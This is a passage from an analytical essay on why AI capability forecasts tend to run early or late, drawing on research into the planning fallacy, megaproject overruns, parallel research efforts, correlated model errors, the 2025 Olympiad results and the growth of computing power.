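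Knowing about the bias is not enough to remove it. In the first two studies in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020), 322 people reported that they usually finished only slightly later than they predicted, and knowing this did not make them less optimistic about a current project. In four further studies, with 1,425 people, some participants worked through a set of similar past projects before predicting, which reduced their optimism in three of the studies.

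### Delays in large projects

Large engineering projects are closer in scale to AI research than a student's essay is. Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on overruns in very large projects for decades. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, compared several types of project for a public inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme. They measured the time from the decision to build until the start of operations.

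| Type of project | Average schedule overrun | Share finishing late | Projects in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 65% | 93% | 191 |
| Rail | 48% | 80% | 308 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 42% | 80% | 274 |
| Coal, gas, oil and diesel power | 36% | 76% | 124 |
| Bridges | 23% | 74% | 51 |
| Tunnels | 22% | 50% | 56 |
| Wind power | 22% | 64% | 53 |
| Roads | 20% | 71% | 963 |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 12% | 50 |
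| Solar power | 0% | 22% | 39 |

A few very late projects raise these averages. Dams took 42% longer than planned on average, but the median dam took 27% longer. Lateness also varies greatly with the kind of work. Nearly all nuclear plants were late, compared with fewer than a quarter of solar plants. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that major projects in general do best when they are fast and modular, which may help explain the difference. Even among engineering projects, no single correction for lateness would suit every case.

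Cost overruns are different from delays, though writers often quote them as if they were the same. The dams in the study cost 96% more than planned on average, more than twice their average delay in percentage terms. About 10% of them had an extreme cost overrun and 6% an extreme delay, but only 2% had both. The two are still connected, because longer projects usually cost more. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that a one-year delay is associated with a cost overrun about 4.6 percentage points higher.

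Psychology may not fully explain these delays. Honest mistakes should make some estimates too long and others too short, and they should shrink as planners gain experience. But most dams were late, and their average overrun had not shrunk in sixty years. Flyvbjerg and Budzier therefore blame both optimism, which they call self-deception, and deliberate political bias. Sponsors competing for funding are more likely to get it if their projects look quick and cheap.

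The statistical evidence for deliberate understatement is mainly about costs. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and concluded that lying best explained their low cost estimates. Planners and institutions could also have an incentive to understate schedules. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), institutions misrepresent timeframes, among other things, to obtain funding, and planners do so to please the institutions. As one remedy, the paper proposes making institutions share financial responsibility for the projects they put forward.

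Overruns alone do not show how much of the understatement is deliberate, since liars and optimists both give dates that are too early. The students in the experiments had no funding to win by promising an early finish, and telling them that the study was about accuracy made no difference. This is good evidence that people can be sincerely optimistic about their own work, but it does not show that the sponsors of dams are.

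If Flyvbjerg is right about the sponsors' motives, late megaprojects are even weaker evidence about capability forecasts. Superforecasters don't win contracts by predicting that someone else's laboratory will produce a capability early. AI researchers might win grants by promising early results, and some of the early promises may have been made for this reason. Simon at least seems to have been sincere, since he was still defending his predictions forty years later.

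### Hofstadter's law and its author

Hofstadter's law comes from his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Kahneman and Tversky had already identified anchoring as a reason that allowing for the law is not enough.

Kokotajlo's claim that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy does not fit computer chess, the example Hofstadter used to illustrate the law. That example concerns the late arrival of a capability rather than one team's late project. Hofstadter was also right about how far away the capability was, since Deep Blue's victory came eighteen years after his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

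Chess fits Kokotajlo's other claim, that the danger lies in how a forecaster arrives at the date, since Simon reasoned partly from his own program. Premise 1 holds as a statement about what the experiments measured. But outsiders often get their dates from people like Simon, and can adopt a planner's optimism along with the date. Chess is only one case, though, and Hofstadter had no count of how often capabilities come late.

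Hofstadter later came to think AI was moving much faster than he had expected. He told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that he had once thought machines with minds at all like ours were centuries away. He had learned to program when the slightest typing error could ruin a program, and making such rigid machines behave fluidly seemed a very distant goal. Then computers beat champions at chess and Go, and began to translate and write poetry. He said the accelerating progress "completely caught me off guard".

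Kim's interview appeared on 29 June 2023, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023). Hofstadter had been a prominent critic of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so he did not suddenly change his mind after ChatGPT.

In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), Hofstadter recalls writing an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" in about 1993. It asked whether intelligent machines that succeeded humanity would count as "us". As his expectations changed, he moved the year in the title to 2093 a few years later, and by June 2025 he was wondering whether to change it again, to 2033.

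These are changes in a forecast, and in 2023 Hofstadter did not think that machines had already overtaken people. He told Kim that part of him expected it in five years, part of him in twenty, and part of him had no idea. His memory of his earlier beliefs is also weaker evidence than a dated prediction. Still, he expected AI to take far too long, even though he wrote the best-known joke about things taking longer than expected. Applying that joke, Hofstadter's law, to his estimate of hundreds of years would have made the estimate even longer.

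### If every project in the field is late

A capability can arrive earlier than forecast even if every project in the field finishes late, because each project is late only compared with its own schedule. This would be true even with a single team, though having rival teams also helps because only one of them needs to succeed.

Suppose a capability needs four advances, each building on the one before. Each team plans to take two years but takes three. Someone who adds up the plans expects the capability after eight years, and it arrives four years late. An observer who has noticed that such advances come every three years correctly predicts twelve years, even though all four projects overran.

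That observer would make the forecast worse by adding a correction for the planning fallacy, because the three-year figure already includes the overruns. Adding another 50% would give a forecast of eighteen years, and the capability would arrive six years before that.

The objection works against an observer who believes the teams' schedules. The observers in the computer study did not fully believe the students' predictions, although their own were clearly related to them. The objection also works if the overruns get worse, because the old rate of progress then no longer holds. And it works if everyone in the field depends on the same unfinished project, because a delay to that project delays them all.

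## Many attempts, one success needed

A project with no slack in its schedule finishes on time only if every step does, so each added step lowers the chance of finishing on time. If a project has seven steps, each with a 90% chance of being on time, and delays are independent, the chance that all seven are on time is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

Delays also accumulate. If the first step overruns by a month, the second starts a month late, and any overrun there adds to the delay. Finishing a step early may not make up the time, because the people needed for the next step may still be busy with other work.

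A field gains a capability as soon as one team succeeds, however slow the others are. The arrival of a capability is therefore a *disjunctive event*, one that happens if at least one of several conditions holds. Suppose ten teams work independently and each has a 5% chance of success in a given year. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. The builders with ten possible problems had the same 40% chance of being late, because any one problem was enough to delay their building.

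Each team's attempt is usually a chain of steps too. If ten independent teams follow the seven-step plan and aim for the same date, each has a 48% chance of meeting it, but the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.15%. On average, about half of the projects finish late, yet the capability is almost certain to arrive by the planned date.

### The first success and the last

The *first-success time* is the time at which the first of several attempts succeeds. Suppose ten teams would each take 20 years on average, and a team still working is as likely to succeed in one month as in any other (an exponential waiting time). Each team's success rate is then 1/20 per year, so the combined rate is 10/20 per year, and the first success takes 2 years on average.

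Nine teams are then still working, so the next success takes another 20/9 years, or about 2.2. The gaps lengthen as fewer teams remain, and the last team needs a further 20 years on average. A programme that needed all ten to succeed would take

20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 59 years.

The calculation assumes that the teams start together, are equally able, never give up and do not affect one another. Its most generous assumption is that a team's chance of success stays constant, so a breakthrough is as likely in the first month as in the two hundredth. Real research often has a minimum duration. If every team needed exactly 20 years, all ten would finish together. Having more teams brings the first success forward only to the extent that their finishing times vary.

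The gain also shrinks as teams join. A second team cuts the average wait from 20 years to 10, but going from ten teams to twenty saves only one year.

### Why a forecaster might still go wrong

Forecasters can account for the number of teams, so having many teams doesn't by itself make capabilities arrive earlier than forecast. Someone who knew there were ten teams, and knew each one's chances, would forecast an average wait of 2 years and be right on average. A planner can likewise account for the seven steps by setting a later date. Arrivals will be repeatedly early only if forecasters misjudge something. They might take the typical team's 20 years as the field's, overlook some of the teams, or know all the individual chances but combine them badly.

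There is experimental evidence that people do combine them badly. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), report a study in which the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. They compared three kinds of bet:

| Bet | Contents of the bag | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a red marble once | 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times running, returning the marble each time | 90% red | 48% |
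| Draw red at least once in seven tries, returning the marble each time | 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven draws. Both times they chose the bet that was less likely to win.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring. People start from the chance of one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little for the other six. They also adjust too little from an unfinished calculation. When high school students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, which equals 40,320, their median answer was 512. Students who saw the same numbers in descending order gave a median answer of 2,250, presumably because their first few multiplications produced a larger number.

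Tversky and Kahneman used the first half of the result to explain why people are too confident of finishing projects on time. They applied the other half to risks such as the failure of a nuclear reactor. People tend to underestimate the chance of such a failure because the reactor can fail if any essential component does.

They did not apply it to technological success, but the structure is the same, with teams in place of components. If ten teams each have an independent 5% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 40%, and the expected wait is about two and a half years. Someone who starts from one team's 5% and raises it only to 20% to allow for the other nine will expect to wait about five years.

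This may cause some early arrivals, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The chances of winning differed by only two percentage points, and a choice between bets shows the direction of an error but not its size. Bar-Hillel's subjects could also calculate every probability exactly, whereas nobody knows a laboratory's chance of success in a given year. A forecaster who extends a graph of benchmark scores doesn't start from one team's chances, so this kind of anchoring wouldn't affect the forecast. If the bias were strong everywhere, cheap green hydrogen should also have arrived sooner than the 2022 tournament's participants expected, since many companies were working on it.

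### Paying for several attempts

In the 1950s the US Air Force had to decide how many attempts at the same weapon to fund. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study for the RAND Corporation, argued for running several at once in the early, cheap stages of development. The case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

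*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out in full a worked example from Richard Nelson's better-known 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which tests show whether the design is good (a 40% chance) or poor. A good design needs another 20 months and $50 million to develop, while a poor one needs another 50 months and $100 million. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes and then develops a good design if it has one.

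| Prototypes built at once | Average total cost | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |

A second prototype saves time and money, because it cuts the chance of having to develop a poor design from 60% to 36%. If each month of delay costs the Air Force another $1 million, three prototypes are best. But the aircraft takes at least 40 months however many prototypes are built, because even a good design takes 20 months to test and 20 to finish.

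Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force drops a poor design and builds another prototype, up to a limit of three, the average cost falls to $80.4 million but the average time rises to 65.7 months. Running attempts in parallel therefore mainly saves time. If each approach has only a 5% chance of working, it takes about 60 of them to have a 95% chance that at least one works.

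The atomic bomb project shows why sponsors pay for several attempts at once. In 1942 the US authorities were supporting five ways of producing the material for a bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. The centrifuge had looked like one of the most promising in December 1941, but it proved too difficult, and they cancelled the plant eleven months later. The other four went into production. The project also developed two bomb designs, and both worked.

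These cases make the contrast between projects and fields less clear. The bomb was one project with one sponsor, but only one of several methods of producing the material had to work. A field can also depend on a chain of steps, for example if every team needs the same new chip before it can start. A date is more vulnerable to delays when more things must all go right, whoever is in charge of them.

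### Discoveries made more than once

Scientists and inventors also make parallel attempts across science, usually without planning to. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and hypothesized that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that the ones made only once are those that need explaining. If that is right, one team's delay seldom holds up a discovery for long, because somebody else will make it.

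But the usual explanation of multiple discovery is also a reason to doubt that the attempts are independent. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, suggests that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Scientists who have never met respond to the same influences. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* makes a similar point about methods: many of the possible ways to attack a problem are public knowledge, so when a problem is widely known, its solutions are too. Several teams are therefore likely to succeed at about the same time, but also to be stuck at the same time.

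Merton cautions that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. He feared that funding bodies trying to avoid duplication would cut that number until the discovery was no longer inevitable. The missing record of failures also makes a list of 150 multiples hard to use in a forecast, because the list shows that independent successes are common but not how often ten teams worked on a problem for decades and all failed.

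### Olympiad gold in July 2025

If ten independent teams each take 20 years on average to succeed, the second success comes about 2.2 years after the first. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI announced a gold-level result on 19 July (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025), and Google announced the second two days later. Both models solved the first five of the six problems but not the last, scoring 35 out of 42.

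OpenAI's effort for the International Mathematical Olympiad was small and started late. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown say the core team had three people. They describe a final push of about two months, and ideas that had begun to come together perhaps six months earlier. The team relied on many colleagues who train and run OpenAI's models. Some of those colleagues were sceptical, and about two months before the contest one of them put the chance of a gold medal at less than a third.

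The team used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. It concentrated on tasks such as proofs, which a computer cannot check simply by comparing the answer with a number. Hsu told Scientific American (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025) that they also let the model think for hours instead of minutes, which brought surprising gains.

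Google's method had much in common with this. The year before, its specialised systems had solved four of the six problems, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a general language model that worked in ordinary English and finished within the students' time limit of four and a half hours. Google trained the model with new reinforcement learning techniques and had it explore several possible solutions at once. OpenAI's team also ran computations in parallel, but would not give details. Unlike OpenAI, Google gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems.

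Other teams reached the same score. The company Harmonic built a system that writes proofs a computer can check, and *Aristotle* (2025) reports that it solved all but the final problem. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a method that can work with different models. One step instructs the model to act only as a verifier, which looks for errors and gaps in a proof without trying to repair them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) mentions a result of this kind from a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. The professor used Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro model with no further training, so the attempt was not independent of Google's.

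The difficulty of the problems explains why the models solved the same five, whether or not they shared methods. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the difficulty of those five between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, a level that only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Epoch AI points out that earlier models were already close to solving the easier five. Any system with an ability in the wide gap between 25 and 50 would have solved the same problems, however its makers had built it.

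The shared date is also less of a coincidence than it looks, because the Olympiad takes place only once a year. A team that became good enough in October and one that did so the following June would both get gold that July. Suppose that ten independent teams each have a 5% chance of reaching gold standard in any year. At the first contest where any team succeeds, there is about a 21% chance that at least two do and about a 3% chance that at least three do. In 2025 at least three did, counting Harmonic.

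By then 5% was obviously too low for a company like Google, which had reached silver standard the year before. If each of ten teams had a 30% chance, three or more would usually have succeeded. But at those odds a year with no successes would be rare, and no team had succeeded in any earlier contest. Several teams' chances must therefore have risen sharply at about the same time. That would result from shared inputs, including published research on training models to reason and the growth of compute, rather than from independent luck.

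### One shared obstacle

Shared inputs can hold back a whole field as well as push it forward. Suppose each team still needs 20 years on average, but spends the first 15 held up by a shared obstacle, such as slow computers, that disappears for everyone at once. Only the remaining 5 years vary independently from team to team.

| Number of teams | Average years to first success, nothing shared | Average years to first success, 15 years shared |
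|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 15.25 |

Having ten teams brings the first success forward by 18 years without the obstacle, but by only 4.5 years with it. The obstacle also shortens the gap between the first and second successes from 2.2 years to less than seven months. We would expect a cluster like the one in July 2025 if the teams had been waiting for the same thing.

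When every attempt comes from the same model and lacks the same insight, a thousand attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. The sixth Olympiad problem shows this on a small scale. OpenAI's team used a lot of compute on it, and Harmonic ran many copies of its system in parallel, but neither solved it. Wei told Sequoia Capital that the path to the proof was very narrow, and that models were weaker at problems that need a leap of insight than at those that break into many small steps.

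Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

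In a simulated job market, up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. An applicant needs only one interview, just as one successful attempt is enough for a capability to arrive. If 20 employers had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none, roughly the share that five or six independent employers would have left out. Some of the models' agreement may have been justified, since some applicants were poorly suited to the job.

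*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test of 15 models. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. That is an improvement, but with just two models that made independent errors, each as accurate as the best one, at least one would have been right on 99.1%. Many attempts also help only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. When the 15 models voted, the majority was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone.

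When models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered questions about future events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

All of these studies measured the mistakes of finished models, not the timing of breakthroughs, and two companies could build similar models by different routes. Still, if their models make the same mistakes, the companies are probably drawing on much the same data and ideas. The similarity is also greatest among the most accurate models, which are the most likely to reach a new capability first.

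Correlation makes a project more likely to finish on time and a field less likely to produce an early success. If each of a plan's seven steps has a 90% chance of being on time, the project has a 48% chance of finishing on time when the steps are independent, and a 90% chance when they are all on time or late together. If each of ten teams has a 5% chance of succeeding this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% when the teams are independent, and 5% when they succeed or fail together. The more the steps or teams depend on a common cause, the less it matters that a project needs every step to be on time while a field needs only one team to succeed.

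A shared obstacle also reverses the forecaster's likely mistake. A forecaster who overlooks the rival teams will expect a capability too late, so it will tend to arrive early. But if a forecaster counts ten teams, treats them as independent and expects the capability in 2 years, it will arrive more than 13 years late if the teams share the 15-year obstacle. Many companies competed to build driverless cars, for example, and had to solve much the same problems.

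### The laboratories of the 1960s

Early AI had few teams, and they were close to one another. The leading American groups of the 1960s were at MIT, Stanford, the Stanford Research Institute and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Simon and Newell worked. The best-known British group was at Edinburgh. There were also smaller groups at other universities and companies, and some that achieved little have probably dropped out of the histories, as Merton's caution suggests.

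The five laboratories had so much in common that they amounted to fewer than five independent attempts. McCarthy had worked at MIT before moving to Stanford, and Lisp, the programming language he designed at MIT, spread to much of the field. Many of the groups also took the same basic approach, using rules of thumb to search through possible moves or steps. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for much of the American work.

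Treating the attempts as independent gives absurd results for chess. If five independent teams had each needed 20 years on average, the chance that none would produce a champion within the ten years Simon forecast would have been only 8%. The chance that none would succeed within forty years would have been about 1 in 22,000. Including the other groups that worked on chess makes these chances even smaller.

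Either chess would have taken each team much longer than 20 years on average, or the same obstacle was holding them all back. A shared obstacle is plausible because every chess programmer of the 1960s had to work with slow computers, but we can't tell which explanation is right from the number of laboratories. A forecaster in 1957 who counted the teams and assumed they were independent would have expected a computer champion even sooner than someone who thought only one team was trying.

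## Computing power that grows outside any one project

Chess programmers in the 1960s needed faster computers, but most of the demand for such machines came from people with no interest in chess. The growth in computing power was *exogenous*, meaning that its cause lay outside the project being forecast. Teams usually leave such growth out of their plans, because a plan describes what the team will do with the equipment it has.

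Suppose a team starts a calculation that will take eight years on its present computer, while computers of the same price double in speed every year. A rival waits two years, buys a machine four times as fast and runs the same calculation in two more years. The rival finishes after four years, when the first team is halfway through. Even if the first team finishes on schedule, a forecast that used its schedule to date the result will be four years too late.

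### When compute reaches the level needed

Call today's compute C₀ and the yearly growth factor g. After t years, compute has grown to C₀ × gᵗ. A capability that needs an amount C* becomes possible when C₀ × gᵗ equals C*, and taking logarithms gives the wait:

t = ln(C*/C₀) / ln(g)

If a capability needs 1,000 times today's compute and compute quadruples every year, reaching that level takes 5.0 years. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes 7.5 years.

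When computing power grows fourfold in a year, that year's gain equals 0.75 of today's level. Someone who expects the same amount to be added every year would expect to wait more than 1,300 years.

Nobody knows C* exactly, but the faster compute grows, the less an error in C* changes the forecast date. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold error moves the date by 1.7 years, compared with 6.6 years if compute doubles every two years. The capability arrives later than forecast if the forecaster underestimated C*, and earlier by the same amount if the forecaster overestimated it by the same factor.

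Growth therefore makes forecast dates more accurate, but it doesn't make capabilities tend to arrive early. That happens only if forecasters underestimate the growth itself. Someone who expects 2.5-fold annual growth and gets fourfold growth will see a capability that needs 1,000 times today's compute arrive about two and a half years early, and the opposite mistake makes it equally late. The error grows with the amount of compute required, reaching about five years for a capability that needs a million times today's compute.

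Hans Moravec's forecasts show how little the estimate of C* can matter. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the mid-1980s he expected robots to need 10 trillion operations a second to match human intelligence, and expected a $10,000 computer to provide this by about 2020 or 2030. He later raised the requirement to 100 trillion operations a second and lowered the price to $1,000, a hundred times as much computing per dollar. His date was still about 2030, because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

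The formula gives the date when enough compute exists. The capability arrives on that date only if nothing else is missing, such as a program that can use the compute. The formula also uses a fixed C*, although better methods can lower it. If they halve the compute needed every year, fourfold annual growth in compute has the effect of eightfold growth, and the wait for the 1,000-fold capability falls from 5.0 years to 3.3.

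### How people judge exponential growth

Psychologists have measured how badly people underestimate growth of this kind. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) summarizes the first well-known experiments, which Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975. A typical series runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975, and the correct prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Most people continued such a series as if its exponent were about a fifth of the true one, or about 4% of the true one when they saw a graph instead of numbers.

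A person who uses a fifth of the correct exponent multiplies by about 1.2 each year instead of 2.7, and predicts about 400 for 1980. The same mistake in the arrival formula makes the wait five times as long, so the 1,000-fold capability would seem 25 years away instead of five.

Participants in those experiments estimated a quantity, whereas people forecasting when a capability will arrive estimate a date. Timmers and Wagenaar tested both tasks with 35 students in Utrecht, using series that shrank exponentially. Some students predicted the value for 1980, and the others predicted when the series would reach a stated level, which was always in 1980. The students who gave dates did better than the model predicted, and the third quartile of their answers was no later than 1982. But people generally find shrinking series easier, so this result may not hold for growing ones.

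More data can make the bias worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same growth curve, represented by three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers made predictions about a third as large as those made by students who saw three. They seem to have judged the growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same curve is divided into more numbers.

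The wording of a growth rate also affects people's estimates. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people read about an epidemic and estimated the number of cases after thirty days. The correct answer was about 13,000. The median estimate was 5,000 among people who read that cases grew by 9% a day, and 15,000 among people who read how long cases took to double. Graphs can help if they have a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth is a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that people greatly underestimated growth on ordinary scales but, in some conditions, predicted it fairly accurately on logarithmic ones.

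People can misremember growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. Their answers rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%. People also don't realise how inaccurate their estimates are, according to *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. A calculator helps with the arithmetic but doesn't correct a misunderstanding of how growth compounds.

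Most of these subjects were students or members of the public working by intuition. Professional AI forecasters use doubling times and logarithmic graphs, the two formats that reduce the bias, so the bias explains the public's errors better than theirs. An expert can do the compounding correctly and still choose too small a growth factor, which is closer to the mistake Todd described of not trusting the faster recent trend.

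### Computer chess from forecast to Deep Blue

Chess programs of the twentieth century mostly chose their moves by searching ahead. The number of positions to examine multiplies with every half-move (one player's turn). Suppose each further half-move multiplies the work by six, even after the program skips obviously poor lines of play. A computer ten million times as fast could then search only nine half-moves deeper in the same time. Exponential growth in computer speed therefore produced only steady growth in search depth.

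Moravec (1998) estimates in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that chess machines could explore about ten million times as many move sequences after the forty years of development up to Deep Blue. Over that period, their playing strength rose fairly steadily from about 800 to over 2,700 on the usual rating scale, or about 80 points for each doubling of speed, though some of the gain came from better programs. By 1997 Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves.

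A ten-million-fold increase over forty years is about 50% a year. At that rate, computing speed would have grown less than sixty-fold in the ten years that Simon allowed in 1957. He did not calculate his forecast this way, but his date would have been right only if a computer chess champion needed less than sixty times the computing speed of 1957, rather than ten million times. The implied underestimate was more than 100,000-fold, but the capability came only thirty years late because computing speed kept growing.

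Simon's contemporaries had a reason to expect speed to matter less. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field that says young AI scientists believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. On this view, the obstacle was a missing principle. Deep Blue's builders, by contrast, credited a large database of openings and endings, scoring rules tuned with grandmasters' help, and above all speed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes half or more of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power, including the changes to algorithms needed to use it.

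A forecaster who had known the true requirement in 1957 could still have predicted too late a date. Computers were doubling in capacity about every two years, and a ten-million-fold increase takes about 23 doublings, or 46 years. The forecast would have been about 2003, six years after Deep Blue's victory.

By the late 1980s, people could see that chess computers were getting close to the best human players. Deep Thought, a computer built by students at Carnegie Mellon University, examined about 700,000 positions a second, and in 1988 it beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Part of its team then joined IBM to build what became Deep Blue.

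According to the newspaper column *'Deep Thought' in chess*, the computer chess researcher Hans Berliner predicted in February 1989 that a successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) quotes Jim Adams, of the Association for Computing Machinery, predicting that a computer would be champion within four years. Experts and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship also estimated when a program would be able to beat the champion. Their median answer was about 2000, and the mean was 2005, excluding those who answered "never".

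| Forecast | Date given | Arrival in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | 1967 | 30 years late |
| Berliner, 1989 | 1992 | 5 years late |
| IBM team's early plan for a match with Kasparov | 1992 | 5 years late |
| Adams, 1990 | 1994 | 3 years late |
| Median at the 1989 championship | about 2000 | 3 years early |

IBM's project schedule called for 1,000 chess processors, which proved too ambitious for a team of three, and Deep Blue did not play Kasparov until 1996. The machine arrived later than its builders had planned, as the planning studies would lead us to expect, but earlier than most people polled in 1989 had guessed. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its chips, was among those polled, and his answer of 1994 was too early.

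The observers may also have underestimated how quickly chess computers would get faster. If the first programs examined about 20 positions a second, as Moravec's ten-million-fold figure implies, speed grew by about 40% a year up to Deep Thought. At that rate, a computer would have reached Deep Blue's speed in about 2005. But speed grew by nearly 90% a year after 1988, because IBM paid for hundreds of specialised chips.

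General progress in chip manufacturing soon made such a large machine unnecessary. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) calculated that a redesigned chip made with a finer manufacturing process could examine about 30 million positions a second, compared with 2 to 2.5 million for the existing chip. He thought the redesigned chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

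### Moravec's thirty-year standstill

Chess programs had access to far more computing power than most AI research did. Moravec claims that while computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, the power available to an individual AI program hardly rose above one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Computers got cheaper, but researchers bought cheaper computers:

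| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | that of a supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
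| 1990 | basic personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

After 1990 the computing power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years computers learned to read handwriting and transcribe speech, and robots drove long distances.

If Moravec is right, this explains some of the late arrivals. He estimates that following a road takes about 100 MIPS. A forecaster who started from 1 MIPS in 1960 and expected a doubling every two years would have predicted 100 MIPS by about 1973. AI researchers got it in the mid-1990s, more than twenty years later. The forecaster could have known exactly how fast computers were improving and still been wrong, because the improvement was not reaching AI programs. In the arrival formula, g was close to 1. If g is exactly 1, researchers never get a capability that needs more compute than they already have.

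Moravec knew the machines well from working on computer vision with a PDP-10 in the early 1970s, but the speeds are his own rough figures and his accounts do not quite agree. In one he says that by 1974 the speed had not changed for twenty years, so the standstill would have begun several years before 1960. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, says researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, while the article published the same year describes machines costing a few million. These discrepancies hardly affect the overall pattern, since even a tenfold error in the early speeds would leave AI programs far behind computers in general.

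The economist Robin Hanson raised a more serious objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He asks whether progress is supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one. If it depends on the typical computer, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the best, Moravec needs evidence about the best machines, but his list covers only typical ones. The distinction matters for arrival dates because the team with the best equipment may well be the first to succeed.

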